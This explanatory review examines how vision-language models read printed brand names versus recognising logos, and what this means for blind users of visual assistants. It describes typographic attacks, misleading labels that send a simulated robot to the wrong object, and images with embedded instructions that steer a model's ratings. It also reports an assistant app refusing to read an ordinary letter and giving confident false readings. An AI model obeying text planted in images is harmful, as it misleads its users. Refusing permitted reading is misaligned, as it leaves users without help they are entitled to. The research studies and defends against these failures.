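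Training specifically for document reading helps. GLM-OCR, a vision-language model built for it, lost only 1.6 points on similar-looking letters and none on shuffled ones.

### Why a fluent transcription is not proof of reading

When a wordmark has its usual spelling, a correct transcription can't show whether the model copied the letters or recognised the word, as with the text logos described earlier. A misprint would show which it did. If a tester printed "Coca-Cloa" on a can, a model that copied the letters would answer "Coca-Cloa". The answer "Coca-Cola" would mean that the model had used enough of the letters to select a name it had learned, without reporting each one as printed.

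This is why a strange mistake such as "Aucinex" can be better evidence of reading than a correct answer.

### A label on an apple

A written word can also contradict the object it is attached to. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) reports that some units inside CLIP, OpenAI's image-and-caption model, responded to both pictures and written words. A well-known photograph from that work, reproduced in The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, shows an apple with a handwritten note that reads "iPod". CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

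OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* named such cases typographic attacks, in which misleading text in a scene makes a model misidentify an object. The mistake is less strange than the name suggests, because CLIP had to pick the label that best matched the image, and an image of the word "iPod" does match the label "iPod". The word outweighed the fruit in that comparison, but CLIP may still have detected the fruit.

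*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a much larger scale. Nine people took 1,162 photographs of 660 kinds of objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, such as a clock next to the word "taxi". For the control version, the researchers covered the word with the note's own colour. This is a good control because the two pictures differ in little except the word.

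Across 99 models of the CLIP type, the word lowered accuracy by 26 points on average, and larger notes did more damage. The researchers also tested models that answer in text, by asking them to choose between the object and the word on the note:

| Model | Blank note | Misleading word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
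| Llama 3.2 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |

Once the note had a word on it, Gemma 3 12B scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing at random between two options, while GPT-4o's score hardly changed.

Both LLaVA models use the same CLIP encoder, which scored only 34% on its own, but the larger LLaVA reached 85%. The encoder must therefore have passed on enough information about the object, and the larger language model seems to have made better use of it.

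Limiting the model to two answers probably makes the problem look worse than it would be in ordinary use, because one of the options was the misleading word and neither was "a clock beside a note that reads 'taxi'". A sticky note is also an unreliable guide to the object beside it, while the name on a package is usually the most reliable guide to the brand. A model that strongly favours printed words would therefore do badly on these photographs but well on most groceries.

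### Robots, and a defence

A wrong label can have physical consequences when a robot acts on it. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) placed misleading labels in a simulated home where a robot had to fetch household objects. The labels led the robot to the wrong object in 40 of 59 cases (68%). The error could persist after the label was out of view because the robot had stored the error in its map of the room.

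The researchers selected the 59 cases from a set of 1,199, keeping only those in which they could clearly attribute a failure to the label, because the robot often failed even without a label. They also added CLIP to the robot's vision system for the test, because the robot's original object detector was not vulnerable in this way. The 68% is therefore a result for this combination of parts, not a general failure rate for household robots.

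In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) looked for a defence against misleading text in pictures. They first tested whether models are misled by the look of the text or by its meaning, which also matters for wordmarks. They took 600 pictures with misleading words and changed only those words. Two open models averaged 57% with the words unchanged. Changing the look of the words, by blurring them or using another typeface, raised this to 65%. Changing or removing their meaning raised it to 87%, close to the 89% the models scored on the pictures without the added words.

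The letters evidently mattered because of the word they spelled. This might not be true of a famous wordmark, since the words added to these pictures had no familiar lettering style.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied whether the added word was relevant to the question. A word that could be an answer, such as a colour when the question asked for a colour, did 10 to 12 points more harm if it was false than if it fitted the picture. If the word was irrelevant to the question, it hardly mattered whether it fitted the picture. This suggests that a rival's name on a package should be especially misleading when the question is "Which brand is this?" A word like "organics" answers that question less directly, but it may still have led Molmo to the wrong milk company.

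Lu and colleagues' defence finds text that might influence the answer and replaces it with unrelated words, in two different versions. It accepts a new answer only if the model gives the same one for both versions, and otherwise keeps the original answer. Over 8,558 test cases, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 47% to 78% and that of GPT-4.1 mini from 73% to 86%.

GPT-4.1 mini was right on 99% of the real photographs with sticky notes, even without any defence. Most of its errors came from a harder set in which a model had chosen the misleading words, where it scored 55%.

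The defence also reduced Qwen's score on ordinary questions that require reading to about 80% of its original value. Brand naming could suffer in the same way, because the wordmark is the text most likely to influence the answer. If the defence replaced the name on a regional juice maker's carton, the model might wrongly name the same famous brand for both edited versions, and the defence would then accept that answer.

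### Text supplied with the question

In one experiment that does concern brands, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025, *Words or Vision*) put the competing text in the prompt instead of the picture. They showed ten models screenshots of web pages and asked which brand each site belonged to. The added text matched the screenshot, pointed to a wrong brand or was irrelevant, and the prompt warned that it might contain errors. The 2,500 examples came from a dataset for detecting fraudulent websites.

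To measure which source a model followed, the researchers first recorded its answer from the screenshot alone and from the text alone. They then took the cases in which those two answers differed and calculated

TPR = T / (T + I)

where T is the share of final answers that matched the text-only answer and I is the share that matched the image-only answer. TPR stands for text preference ratio. A value of 100% means that whenever the model followed one of the two sources, it followed the text.

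| Model | Correct with screenshot alone | Correct with misleading text added | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 89.8% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 90.2% | 90.2% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 89.7% | 86.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.8% | 84.8% | 7.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 83.0% | 60.0% | 40.7% |
| Molmo-7B | 87.4% | 41.4% | 60.4% |

Molmo lost more than half of its correct answers, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet were unaffected. The preference also depends on the task, since the TPR for misleading text was far higher on general questions about photographs (27% for GPT-4o and 29% for Qwen2-VL-7B) than on brands. Perhaps the models relied mostly on the screenshot in the brand task because it usually shows the brand plainly.

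These figures measure how far a model relies on text supplied with the question. Because that text never passed through the image encoder, the figures do not show how the model weighs a printed name against a logo. The screenshots probably also contained the sites' names in ordinary type, so a model that followed the image may have done so by reading the name. The experiment is more relevant to an assistant that runs a separate text-recognition program and adds the output to the prompt. If the program misread a package, a model like Molmo-7B might follow the error even with the name clearly visible in the photograph.

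### From counting stripes to naming brands

None of the counting experiments used an open question to ask models to name the brand on an altered product, so their relevance to brand naming is debatable.

Counting errors may be relevant here because they depend on recognition. A model is unlikely to report three stripes on a shoe that has four unless it has linked the design to Adidas. If no name is legible on the shoe, the mistake is evidence that the model recognised the brand without reading its name. It also suggests that a general resemblance is enough for recognition, in which case the model would easily mistake an imitation for the real brand.

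Vo and colleagues tested this more directly by asking whether the logos on the altered shoes were Adidas logos. They counted "no" as correct because of the extra stripe. In the example they print, all five models answered "yes", including o3, which had correctly counted four stripes on the same shoes. Across all seven topics, the models answered only 25% of such questions correctly.

But "yes" is a reasonable answer. The shoe still resembles Adidas more than any other brand, and a person who wants to know what they are holding would learn more from "Adidas" than from "no". Naming a brand doesn't require an exact count of its stripes. Ignoring small departures from the usual design can make a model miscount, but it also helps the model name the brand when a logo is creased, worn or half hidden by a shoelace.

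The size of the effect also varies too much between tasks to predict one from another. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested models on altered pictures in five areas. GPT-5 correctly answered 15% of the counting questions, 44% of the fashion questions and 85% of the industry questions, and nearly all its errors were the answers expected for an unaltered picture. A score of 6% for counting parts of logos therefore can't be used to estimate how often a model would misname the brand.

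The stronger lesson from the stripes is that a model, once it has identified a brand, may describe details of the usual design that are not in the picture. Similarly, some of the captions of blind people's photographs quoted lettering that was not on the packages. The stripe count is an unusually clear case because the researchers knew exactly what was on the shoe.

A direct test of brand naming would put one company's name on another company's package, in the usual place and at the usual size, and ask the model an open question. The tester would count how often the model gave the printed name, the brand the design belongs to, both or neither. Existing experiments come close, but the words on the sticky notes were unrelated to the objects, and the web-page experiments put the misleading brands in the prompt. Judging by the sticky-note results, smaller open models would probably give the printed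 name quite often. This is less certain for stronger models, because going by the name on a package usually gives the right answer.

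## Whether reading and recognising are separate inside the model

A model that follows the printed name on a package might process letters and designs in different parts of its network, or it might process them together and give the letters more weight. Its answers alone can't show which it does, so researchers have also examined and altered the activity inside models.

Reading and recognising are separate to the extent that a change inside the model can impair one without impairing the other. In most models they can't be completely separate, because letters and logos pass through the same encoder and projector, and the model generates both kinds of answer the same way, one token at a time. The processing between the projector and the output could still differ.

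One such change is weak evidence. Reading small letters is a delicate task, and almost any damage might spoil it before a model stops recognising a red can, just as a blurred photograph loses its text before its colours. A convincing case needs two changes with opposite effects:

| Change inside the model | Unfamiliar juice carton with a clear name | Nike swoosh without letters |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress reading | Model can't name the brand | Model still names Nike |
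| Suppress recognition | Model still names the brand | Model can't name Nike |

The experiments so far cover only parts of this table. A few used logos or the names of news outlets, but most used street signs, documents or animals, and their results apply to packaging only by analogy.

### Thirty-two coordinates in the projector

The most direct evidence about brands comes from Li and colleagues, who looked for the source of the text that models invent for logos without letters. They used the open model LLaVA-1.6 13B because they needed access to a model's internal vectors.

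For each logo, LLaVA's projector produces N vectors Z₁, …, Z_N, each with several thousand coordinates. The researchers averaged them into one:

z̄ = (1/N) Σᵢ Zᵢ

They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something about a model from its internal vectors. This one predicted whether LLaVA would invent text for a pure symbol (y = 1) or not (y = 0):

p(y = 1 | z̄) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z̄ + b))

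The training procedure chose the weights w and the constant b to minimise

−(1/M) Σₘ [yₘ log pₘ + (1 − yₘ) log(1 − pₘ)] + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where M is the number of logos and pₘ is the predicted probability for logo m. The first part grows when the predictions are wrong. The second grows with the size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero and leaves a small set of coordinates that predict invented text.

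A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues then ran an ablation, removing part of the model's internal activity to see what changes. They set the 32 coordinates with the largest weights to zero in every image vector before the language model received it.

The rate of invented text on pure symbols fell by 29.6 percentage points, while accuracy on text logos fell by 3.2 points. Zeroing 32 random coordinates changed the results by less than one point.

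LLaVA had invented text for about 66% of the symbols in the main test. If the ablation started from a similar rate, more than half of the invented text remained. The loss on text logos also matters more than its size suggests, because LLaVA had made almost no errors on them before. But LLaVA could still copy the great majority of the words, so the ablation had not simply made it less likely to write text.

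The role of the 32 coordinates is less clear. They might encode the brand's identity, so that LLaVA wrote fewer names after the ablation because it no longer recognised the logos. Or they might make a familiar logo resemble written text, so that without them LLaVA could still recognise the brand but would be less likely to report its name as visible. Asking LLaVA "Which brand is this?" after the ablation would separate these explanations, but the researchers didn't run this test.

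If the first explanation is right, the experiment provides the case in the bottom row of the table, where recognition got worse and reading stayed mostly intact. If the second is right, the experiment shows confusion between the two abilities and doesn't settle whether they are separate.

The random control is also rather easy to pass, since 32 random coordinates may carry little information. A harder control would zero 32 coordinates that predict something else about the logo, such as its colour. The samples were small too, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the ablation does not fully prove causation. The result may also depend on LLaVA's design, which includes a separate image encoder that some newer models lack.

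### Removing the text signal

Steinberg and Gal made the opposite change, suppressing reading and testing what else suffered. In symbols, the difference between a model's internal vectors for their original and inpainted photographs is:

Δh = h_original − h_inpainted

They calculated this for 315 pictures at each layer and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. To suppress the top n directions, they subtracted the part of the vector that lay along each one:

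h′ = h − Σᵢ (h · pcᵢ) pcᵢ

where pcᵢ is the i-th direction, with a length of 1. At layer 17 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-4B, a single direction accounted for 72.9% of the variation between the pictures with and without text. A signal this concentrated should be easier to remove without disturbing the rest.

Suppression had its largest effect at different depths in different models. In Qwen3-VL-4B, which feeds visual information into several early layers, the effect for photographs was largest around layers 16 to 20. In Phi-4 and InternVL3.5-4B, which feed it all in at the start, the effect was largest between layers 2 and 9.

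The researchers then tested the altered models on counting objects, judging spatial relations and answering general questions about photographs. The table gives accuracy before and after suppression, using the setting the researchers highlight for each model.

| Model | Counting | Spatial relations | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 91.4% → 95.7% | 81.5% → 79.5% | 75.0% → 76.0% |
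| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2% → 93.1% | 82.0% → 79.0% | 72.0% → 58.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 90.3% → 95.9% | 78.0% → 72.0% | 66.0% → 60.0% |
| Phi-4 | 89.2% → 93.5% | 62.2% → 49.0% | 66.0% → 53.5% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 78.9% → 69.2% | 69.2% → 25.0% | 64.0% → 42.0% |

Qwen3-VL-4B shows the clearest separation. Suppressing the text lowered its reading accuracy by 56 points, but its other scores barely fell or rose instead. In each of the other models, it also considerably damaged at least one other ability. Some of the loss on general questions could be a direct result of lost reading, if a few of those questions depended on signs in the photographs.

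InternVL looks like the strongest case against separation, and Steinberg and Gal conclude that its early layers tightly combine text with general vision. But their appendix reports that suppressing five directions in layers 19 to 22 lowered reading performance by 73 points and spatial accuracy by only about 4, while performance on counting and general questions hardly changed. Text and other visual information may therefore be combined early in InternVL and easier to separate later.

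The improvement in counting is less certain. Steinberg and Gal suggest that text competes with other visual information for space in the vectors. However, across the 14 settings they tried on Qwen3-VL-4B, the effect on counting ranged from a gain of 6.9 points to a loss of 18.5. Two of their tables also give different results for the same setting, a gain of 2.1 points in one and a loss of 3.5 in the other.

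None of these tasks requires naming a brand. Naming Nike from its swoosh, unlike counting cups, involves retrieving a learned word for a particular design, and that step could share more of the model's components with reading. Testing the altered Qwen3-VL-4B on logos that contain no text would be a fairly simple way to find out.

A word's influence on an answer may also spread more widely than the signal that Steinberg and Gal removed. In *Don't Look at the Numbers*, Shalankin (2026) printed instructions such as "Rate this image as 2/10" on street photographs and asked six models to rate how attractive the pictures were. The printed numbers shifted every model's ratings, but the main direction in the internal vectors accounted for less than 25% of the variation. Probes could identify the number at earlier layers than those that best predicted a model's ratings. The study concerned ratings,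 so it is only an analogy for how a printed name might influence the choice of a brand.

### Are there parts that only read?

Another approach is to look for components that specialise in text, usually among the attention heads, which move information between positions in the sequence. For example, a head might carry information from the patches showing "Coc" to the position where the model is about to write its answer.

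*How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* provides evidence that some attention heads specialise in reading text in images. Disabling 20 of these heads lowered scores on questions about document images about twice as much as disabling 20 heads that retrieve information from ordinary text. On separate sets of questions about passages supplied as text, disabling the retrieval heads lowered scores more.

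Steinberg and Gal also disabled the 93 heads in Qwen3-VL-4B that attended most selectively to text. This lowered reading scores by 8 points and raised counting scores by 5. Disabling 93 random heads lowered reading scores by about 2 points and counting scores by about 7.

Later work suggests that these heads have uses beyond reading. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) examined the two heads in Qwen3-VL-2B with the highest reading scores, using a picture of a mouse with a subtitle. The heads attended to the subtitle when the prompt asked for the text, and to the mouse when it asked for the animal. Across the models tested, replacing the output of the top 10% of such heads with its average destroyed their ability to read text.

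*From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) similarly finds that reading heads in Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL overlap with heads that copy and retrieve information in general. Extra training for text recognition mostly changed how strongly the models used these heads, and brought few new ones into use.

These results are compatible with Steinberg and Gal's. The same heads could carry both kinds of information along different directions in the vectors. If the heads work this way for packaging, they would retrieve information about the letters when a user asks what is written, about the bee when a user asks about the mascot, and possibly about both when a user asks about the brand. Disabling the heads would then impair both reading and recognition, while suppressing the right direction might impair only one.

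### When the model identifies the logo

*Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) examines a later step, from identifying something in a picture to recalling a fact about it. Its dataset, PopVQA, contains 15,395 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and brand logos. About 585 of them (3.8%) are logos.

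The researchers first asked each model to name the subject of every picture. For the subjects it named correctly, they asked factual questions twice, once with the picture and once with the name in writing. The results for logos were:

| Model | Logos named | Facts correct, given the logo | Facts correct, given the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 343 | 27.0% | 43.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 416 | 54.6% | 63.0% |
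| Qwen2-VL | 462 | 36.3% | 41.1% |

The models had already shown they could name these brands, so their lower scores with the logo can't come simply from failing to identify the brand. Identifying a brand and using knowledge about it are therefore at least partly different steps. However, the table doesn't show whether the models identified brands by reading or by recognising them, because logos often include the brand's name.

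Cohen and colleagues used activation patching to find out when identification happens. This technique copies internal activity from one run of a model into another. If the second run's answer changes to match the first, the copied activity carried the information that changed it. In one example, they ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on a picture of the basketball player LeBron James and replaced its image vectors at layer 14 with those from a run on the Spotify logo. LLaVA answered "Spotify".

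Patches up to layer 14 had this effect for every pair of subjects of different types. The effect reversed sharply at about layer 20 of 32, and after layer 25 the model reliably named the original subject. By then, the positions where the model writes its answer had evidently received the identity from the image vectors.

A second experiment tested how much of the identification the image encoder had already done. The researchers kept the image vectors in their initial state through layer 20, so the language model could use them but not process them further. A model with the SigLIP encoder still named almost half of the subjects it had previously identified, and a version with a CLIP encoder named more than 30%. Both types of encoder learn from captioned images, so this fits the idea that the look of a logo can become linked to a name before the language model receives the image. The researchers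 didn't report this result for logos alone.

The Spotify example shows how patching could test the two routes, but copying the vectors for a whole image moves its lettering and design together. A tester could instead take two photographs of a can with different names on it and copy only the vectors that cover the printed name. This would still separate the two imperfectly, because each patch's vector also depends on neighbouring patches, so some information about the name would spread to the red background.

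### Letters that the model can copy but not use

Reading may itself consist of more than one ability. Shi (2026), in *VLMs Read Aloud*, gave models pictures of short passages that contained the answer to a question. When the letters were 15 pixels tall, Qwen3-VL-8B's transcripts contained the correct answer for 84% of the questions.

Shi then compared its accuracy on those questions when it had its own transcript and when it had only the picture:

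G = accuracy from the transcript − accuracy from the picture

The model answered 66.4% of questions correctly from the transcript and 55.7% from the picture, so the gap G was 10.7 points. Most of its wrong answers from the picture were other names or terms in the same passage, not misread words. A larger Qwen model could transcribe more but had a larger gap of 14 points. GPT-6.1's gap was 3.6 points and Gemini 4 had none. Models that reason in writing before answering tended to have small gaps, apparently because their reasoning quotes the passage.

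These were documents, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did something similar when it quoted "ORGANICS" from the milk carton without giving it as the brand. A single caption isn't enough to show that the cause was the same.

Shi also examined when Qwen3-VL-8B uses the letters. Shi blocked the answer's access to the picture one layer at a time and found that the model draws on the picture mainly in layers 14 to 30 of 36. Shi then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-choosing step to vectors from earlier layers. The printed words became detectable only from layer 24 and reached half their peak strength at layer 30. Shi estimates that 81% of the information the answer uses from the picture reaches it before the letters have become words.

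If packaging works the same way, the letters in "Coca-Cola" may influence the answer while they are still partly a visual pattern, and the model doesn't transcribe the name internally before looking up the brand. That would make reading more like recognising a logo. However, the logit lens could miss words stored in a form that the final step can't decode, so the model may identify the letters earlier than the logit lens suggests.

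### Seeing a detail and acting on it

Models can also have visual information other than text without using it. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models lose visual details that contradict their memory. They used pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs, from the same collection as the altered Adidas shoes. They then tried to redraw each picture from a model's final image vectors. The drawing system had learned only from ordinary photographs, so it was unlikely to add an extra leg by itself.

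The redrawn animals had the altered number of legs in 93% to 98% of cases, depending on the model, although all three models had almost always failed to report that number. The information was present but had not determined the answer. But a trained drawing system might extract details that the language model can't easily use.

The researchers also built a test of whether models can choose between the image and their memory. In each of its 3,049 examples, a model gets the same question twice, once with the instruction to consider only the image and once with the instruction to ignore it. The model passes only if it favours the right answer both times, so one that always followed the image would score zero. Six models averaged 14.7%. Further training on one of the five types of question raised this to 52.7%.

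The team then found a direction u inside each trained model that affected this choice and used it in the original, untrained model:

h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu

The formula replaces the vector's component along u with a fixed value c, which has one setting for following the image and another for following memory. This raised the average from 14.7% to 37.7% without any instruction in the prompt. Using a random direction instead of u lowered it to 5.9%.

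*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies the same choice by patching. For example, given a picture of a blue strawberry, researchers copy the model's activity from a run prompted for the visible colour into a run prompted for the usual colour, and count how often the answer changes from red to blue.

Both studies concern the difference between using the image and using memory, not the difference between reading and recognising. Recognising the Nike swoosh requires both image and memory, since the image supplies the shape and memory supplies the name. Steering a model towards the image might make it report an extra stripe more reliably but could also make it worse at naming the brand. The experiments covered attributes such as colour, count and size, so the effect on brand naming remains open.

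### Characters and squares

Levental (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, found a large difference in how models handle text and shapes, without looking inside a model. He drew 15 grids, each 15-by-15, and asked Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Thinking to transcribe them. In one version, a "#" marked each filled cell and a full stop marked each empty one. In the other, the filled cells were black squares.

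The scores combine the share of filled cells that a model found with the share of its marked cells that were right:

| Model | Characters | Black squares | Squares labelled 0 or 1 (three grids) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 79.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 84.0% | 39.2% | 51.1% |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 62.8% | 28.7% | 85.7% |

The scores for black squares are very low. The published figures imply that about 27% of the cells were filled, so a model that marked every cell would have scored about 42%. Gemini did much better on the five emptiest grids, averaging 68%, so a general inability to see squares does not explain the low scores.

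Levental concludes that models behave "as if" they had one pathway for text and another for other shapes, and he stresses that this describes their behaviour. The results from the labelled squares support his conclusion for Claude and Gemini, which recovered most of the lost accuracy once the cells contained digits.

But something other than two pathways could explain the result. Copying characters into an answer may be easier than converting shapes into characters, and a row of characters gives a model separate items to keep in order. Adding gridlines hardly helped Claude, so merging squares is a less likely cause. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) adds that the test used consumer apps, which give a researcher less control over the model's settings than direct access does.

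The task also requires exact positions, which brand recognition usually doesn't. A model can recognise the Adidas stripes without locating exactly where each one begins. The grid task is therefore more like counting the stripes than naming the company.

### Where the name and the logo meet

Even if reading and recognition start out separate, both have to affect the same answer. Liao and Cao (2026) tested this in *Brand-as-Memory* by showing Qwen2.5-VL-7B the same news articles under different mastheads and asking whether the source was credible.

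The model's preference for "yes" over "no" varied with the printed name by 10.9 on a logarithmic scale, from the *National Enquirer* at the bottom to *The New York Times* at the top. With logos instead of printed names, the range was 7.1. The model preferred "yes" for a poorly sourced article from a reputable outlet and "no" for a well-sourced article from a disreputable one. An identified brand can therefore change a later judgment that is not about the brand's name.

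The evidence that the model processes the name and the logo separately is weaker. Liao and Cao describe the logos as having no readable brand text, but the BBC's logo consists of its three letters. Activation patching placed the effect of the masthead at layers 19 to 21 of 28, but the reported comparison used printed names, so it doesn't show where a logo would take effect. They also patched the last position before the answer, which every cue must eventually influence to affect the answer, so two cues that arrived there by different routes could look alike.

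## What a visual assistant can reliably tell its user

A person who hears "Tide PODS" from a phone usually can't tell whether the model read the name, recognised the bag or filled in missing letters, and a blind person may have no quick way to check. In March 2025, Garg and colleagues asked 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States how they used such answers. More than 45% said they relied mostly or almost always on AI to read medication labels, and 69% did so for food labels. All of them used AI tools regularly and more than 80% had a university degree, so the figures don't describe blind people in general.

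The respondents also rated how often they encountered different kinds of error, from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). Accurate captions that left out something important averaged 3.8, partly correct captions 3.3, inaccurate captions 3.2 and completely invented ones 2.7. The missing details were often brand names, varieties and ingredients. One person complained of hearing "beans" without the type of bean.

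These ratings cover only errors that people noticed. Someone who asked for the flavour will notice if it is missing, but a wrong brand name can sound as plausible as the right one. More than half of the respondents rarely or never had a sighted person check a caption. Garg and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which blind participants noticed only half of a food recogniser's mistakes. Wrong names may therefore be more common than the ratings suggest.

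### The models behind the apps

The most popular tools in the survey were Be My AI (used by 77% of respondents), Microsoft's Seeing AI (70%) and ChatGPT (38%). According to Garg and colleagues, all three ran on GPT-4-class models from OpenAI at the time. Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, which 29% used, ran on a version of Llama.

Be My AI comes from Be My Eyes, a Danish company that connects blind people with sighted volunteers. According to OpenAI's *Be My Eyes*, the company began building the assistant on GPT-4 when the model's image input was still a research preview. The company's help page, *Be My AI*, attributes the tool's abilities to "the GPT language model from OpenAI", a name that covers several generations. Microsoft's *Seeing AI App Launches on Android* is similarly general, crediting "the latest advances in AI at Microsoft".

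An app can change its model without changing its name, so the results for GPT-4.1 may not describe what either app does in December 2026. The apps also add their own instructions and camera features, which can make the same model behave differently.

### How each route fails in use

Models read a label less accurately when it is blurred, cropped or rotated, as the lower scores on flawed photographs showed. Small print is usually the first to become unreadable. Garg and colleagues observed that rotation interfered more with fine text than with large brand names and logos. Only Gemini correctly identified the product and brand of a rotated single-serving pod of Bigelow herb tea.

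Curved labels are less of a problem than they used to be, at least for naming the product. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites an older test in which Seeing AI and another reading device recognised only 13% of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. In Garg and colleagues' clean photographs, GPT-4.1 captioned 99% of products with curved labels correctly, about the same as for other products. But a caption could count as correct without including the directions for use, and one survey respondent said apps still didn't read all the instructions on eye drop bottles.

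A model that recognises the brand can still get the product wrong. Another respondent, whose husband is severely allergic to peaches, described an AI tool that had identified canned pears as canned peaches. If the company sells both fruits in similar tins, naming it correctly would not have prevented the mistake and might have made the answer sound more trustworthy.

Similarly, Llama correctly named the brand on the blurred can of Great Value kidney beans but described the contents as tomato soup. Great Value is Walmart's own brand and appears on a wide range of foods, so the name alone does little to identify what is in the can.

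Recognition also depends on which designs a model has learned. The version of GPT-4o that Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2023, but people were photographing products with it in late 2024. It could not have learned a package introduced after the cutoff, though it could still have read the name on it. A model may also mistake a look-alike for the real brand, as the Adidas shoes with a fourth stripe suggested. Neither study measured how often redesigned or imitated packages cause errors.

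Completion is harder for a user to detect because the answer sounds like a transcription, as does a guess based on even less evidence. Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, tested open models on videos recorded by blind people, including some questions whose answers were not in the video. In one example, the model answered "Amazon" to the question "What does this parcel say?" That is a reasonable guess about a parcel, but the user had asked for the words on it.

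### Two weeks of everyday questions

To study use outside a prepared test, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues built an app on GPT-4o and gave it to 20 blind and low-vision people, who each used it for two weeks between October and December 2024. The app described a photograph in one sentence, and the person could then ask questions about it. The researchers collected 551 diary entries and checked the app's answers against the photographs.

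The opening descriptions contained nothing false in 92% of cases, but a single sentence offers few chances to make a mistake and can leave out the brand altogether. The answers to follow-up questions were much worse. Of 549 questions answerable from the photographs, the app answered 57% fully correctly. It included false information in 22% of its replies and declined to answer 11% of the questions.

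Requests to read text or graphics had the highest error rate. Of these 156 requests, the app gave false information for 54, gave a correct or partly correct answer to 64, declined to answer 28, and failed in other ways on the rest. So 46% of the 118 answers it gave contained something false. Many of the errors were small but consequential, such as a wrong cooking time or 200 mg instead of 100 mg.

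Participants still rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.8 out of 5 on average. They were experienced users, and the researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on the app alone, so their ratings don't mean they would have acted on every answer.

The app's refusals were a poor indicator of whether text was legible, so counting them would not show much about how well the app recognised its limits. Most refusals concerned content that the model treated as sensitive. It refused to read the details on one person's letter but transcribed another's in full, including salary payments. When text was unreadable, it tended to give a confident answer anyway.

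The language of the question can determine whether a model answers. Karamolegkou and colleagues translated 500 questions about blind people's photographs into 34 languages. Qwen2-VL scored 62% in English and 45% in the other languages, while PaliGemma scored 76% and 17%. Some of the loss came from models replying in English. But in one example, a model gave a book's title when asked in English, and when asked in Greek about the same photograph, it replied in Greek that the question could not be answered.

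### How consistent newer models are

These evaluations used models from 2024 and 2025. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably 18 newer models answered 544 questions that most people find easy. More than half of the questions had an image, and the tasks included reading distorted text, counting objects and identifying colours. The exam does not test brand naming, but a visual assistant needs several of the skills it covers.

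Each model answered every question six times. If c of the six answers were correct, the chance that four drawn at random would all be correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from n. A model that was right five times out of six scores 5/15, or 33%, on this measure. The questions came in groups of four similar ones, and multiplying the four chances gives the probability of getting all 16 answers right.

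| Model | Single answer correct | All 16 correct | All 16 correct, vision questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 51.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 21.3% |

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Sixteen percent of the failures involved an object that was partly hidden, overlapping or drawn over, so a label partly covered by a thumb may also cause mistakes. Giving the models more time to reason helped little with pictures, raising the all-16 score by about 6 points for reading text in images, compared with 28 points for following strict written constraints.

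The questions were chosen because at least one earlier model had failed them, so the scores probably understate reliability on ordinary requests. But the scores may overstate reliability for blind users, because many of the pictures were AI-generated and photographs taken by blind people have more blur and bad framing.

Asking GPT-6.2 Astra the same question again would rarely expose an error. It got 97.9% of the questions right at least once in four attempts and 97.5% right all four times, so it gave a mixture of right and wrong answers to only about 0.4% of them. Most of its mistakes recurred every time. GPT-6 Luna gave mixed answers to about a quarter of the questions, so a changed answer would be a more useful warning from that model.

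### When a guess is worth hearing

An assistant could avoid many false names by staying silent whenever it was unsure, but it would also withhold guesses that might help its user. One participant in the diary study wanted "at least best-effort estimates with caveats". Another wanted the app to introduce doubtful answers with wording like "this is probably". Users often have other evidence, such as the weight of a tin or the memory of what they bought, so someone choosing between a tin of soup and a tin of beans may need only a hint.

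Suppose that a correct name is worth b to the user, a wrong name costs c, and silence is worth nothing. If the name is correct with probability p, giving it is better than silence when

p × b > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (b + c)

If a wrong name does as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong name does 19 times as much harm, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 95% sure. Naming the wrong cola probably does about as much harm as naming the right one does good. For a person with a peach allergy, naming the wrong fruit could do far more than 19 times as much harm.

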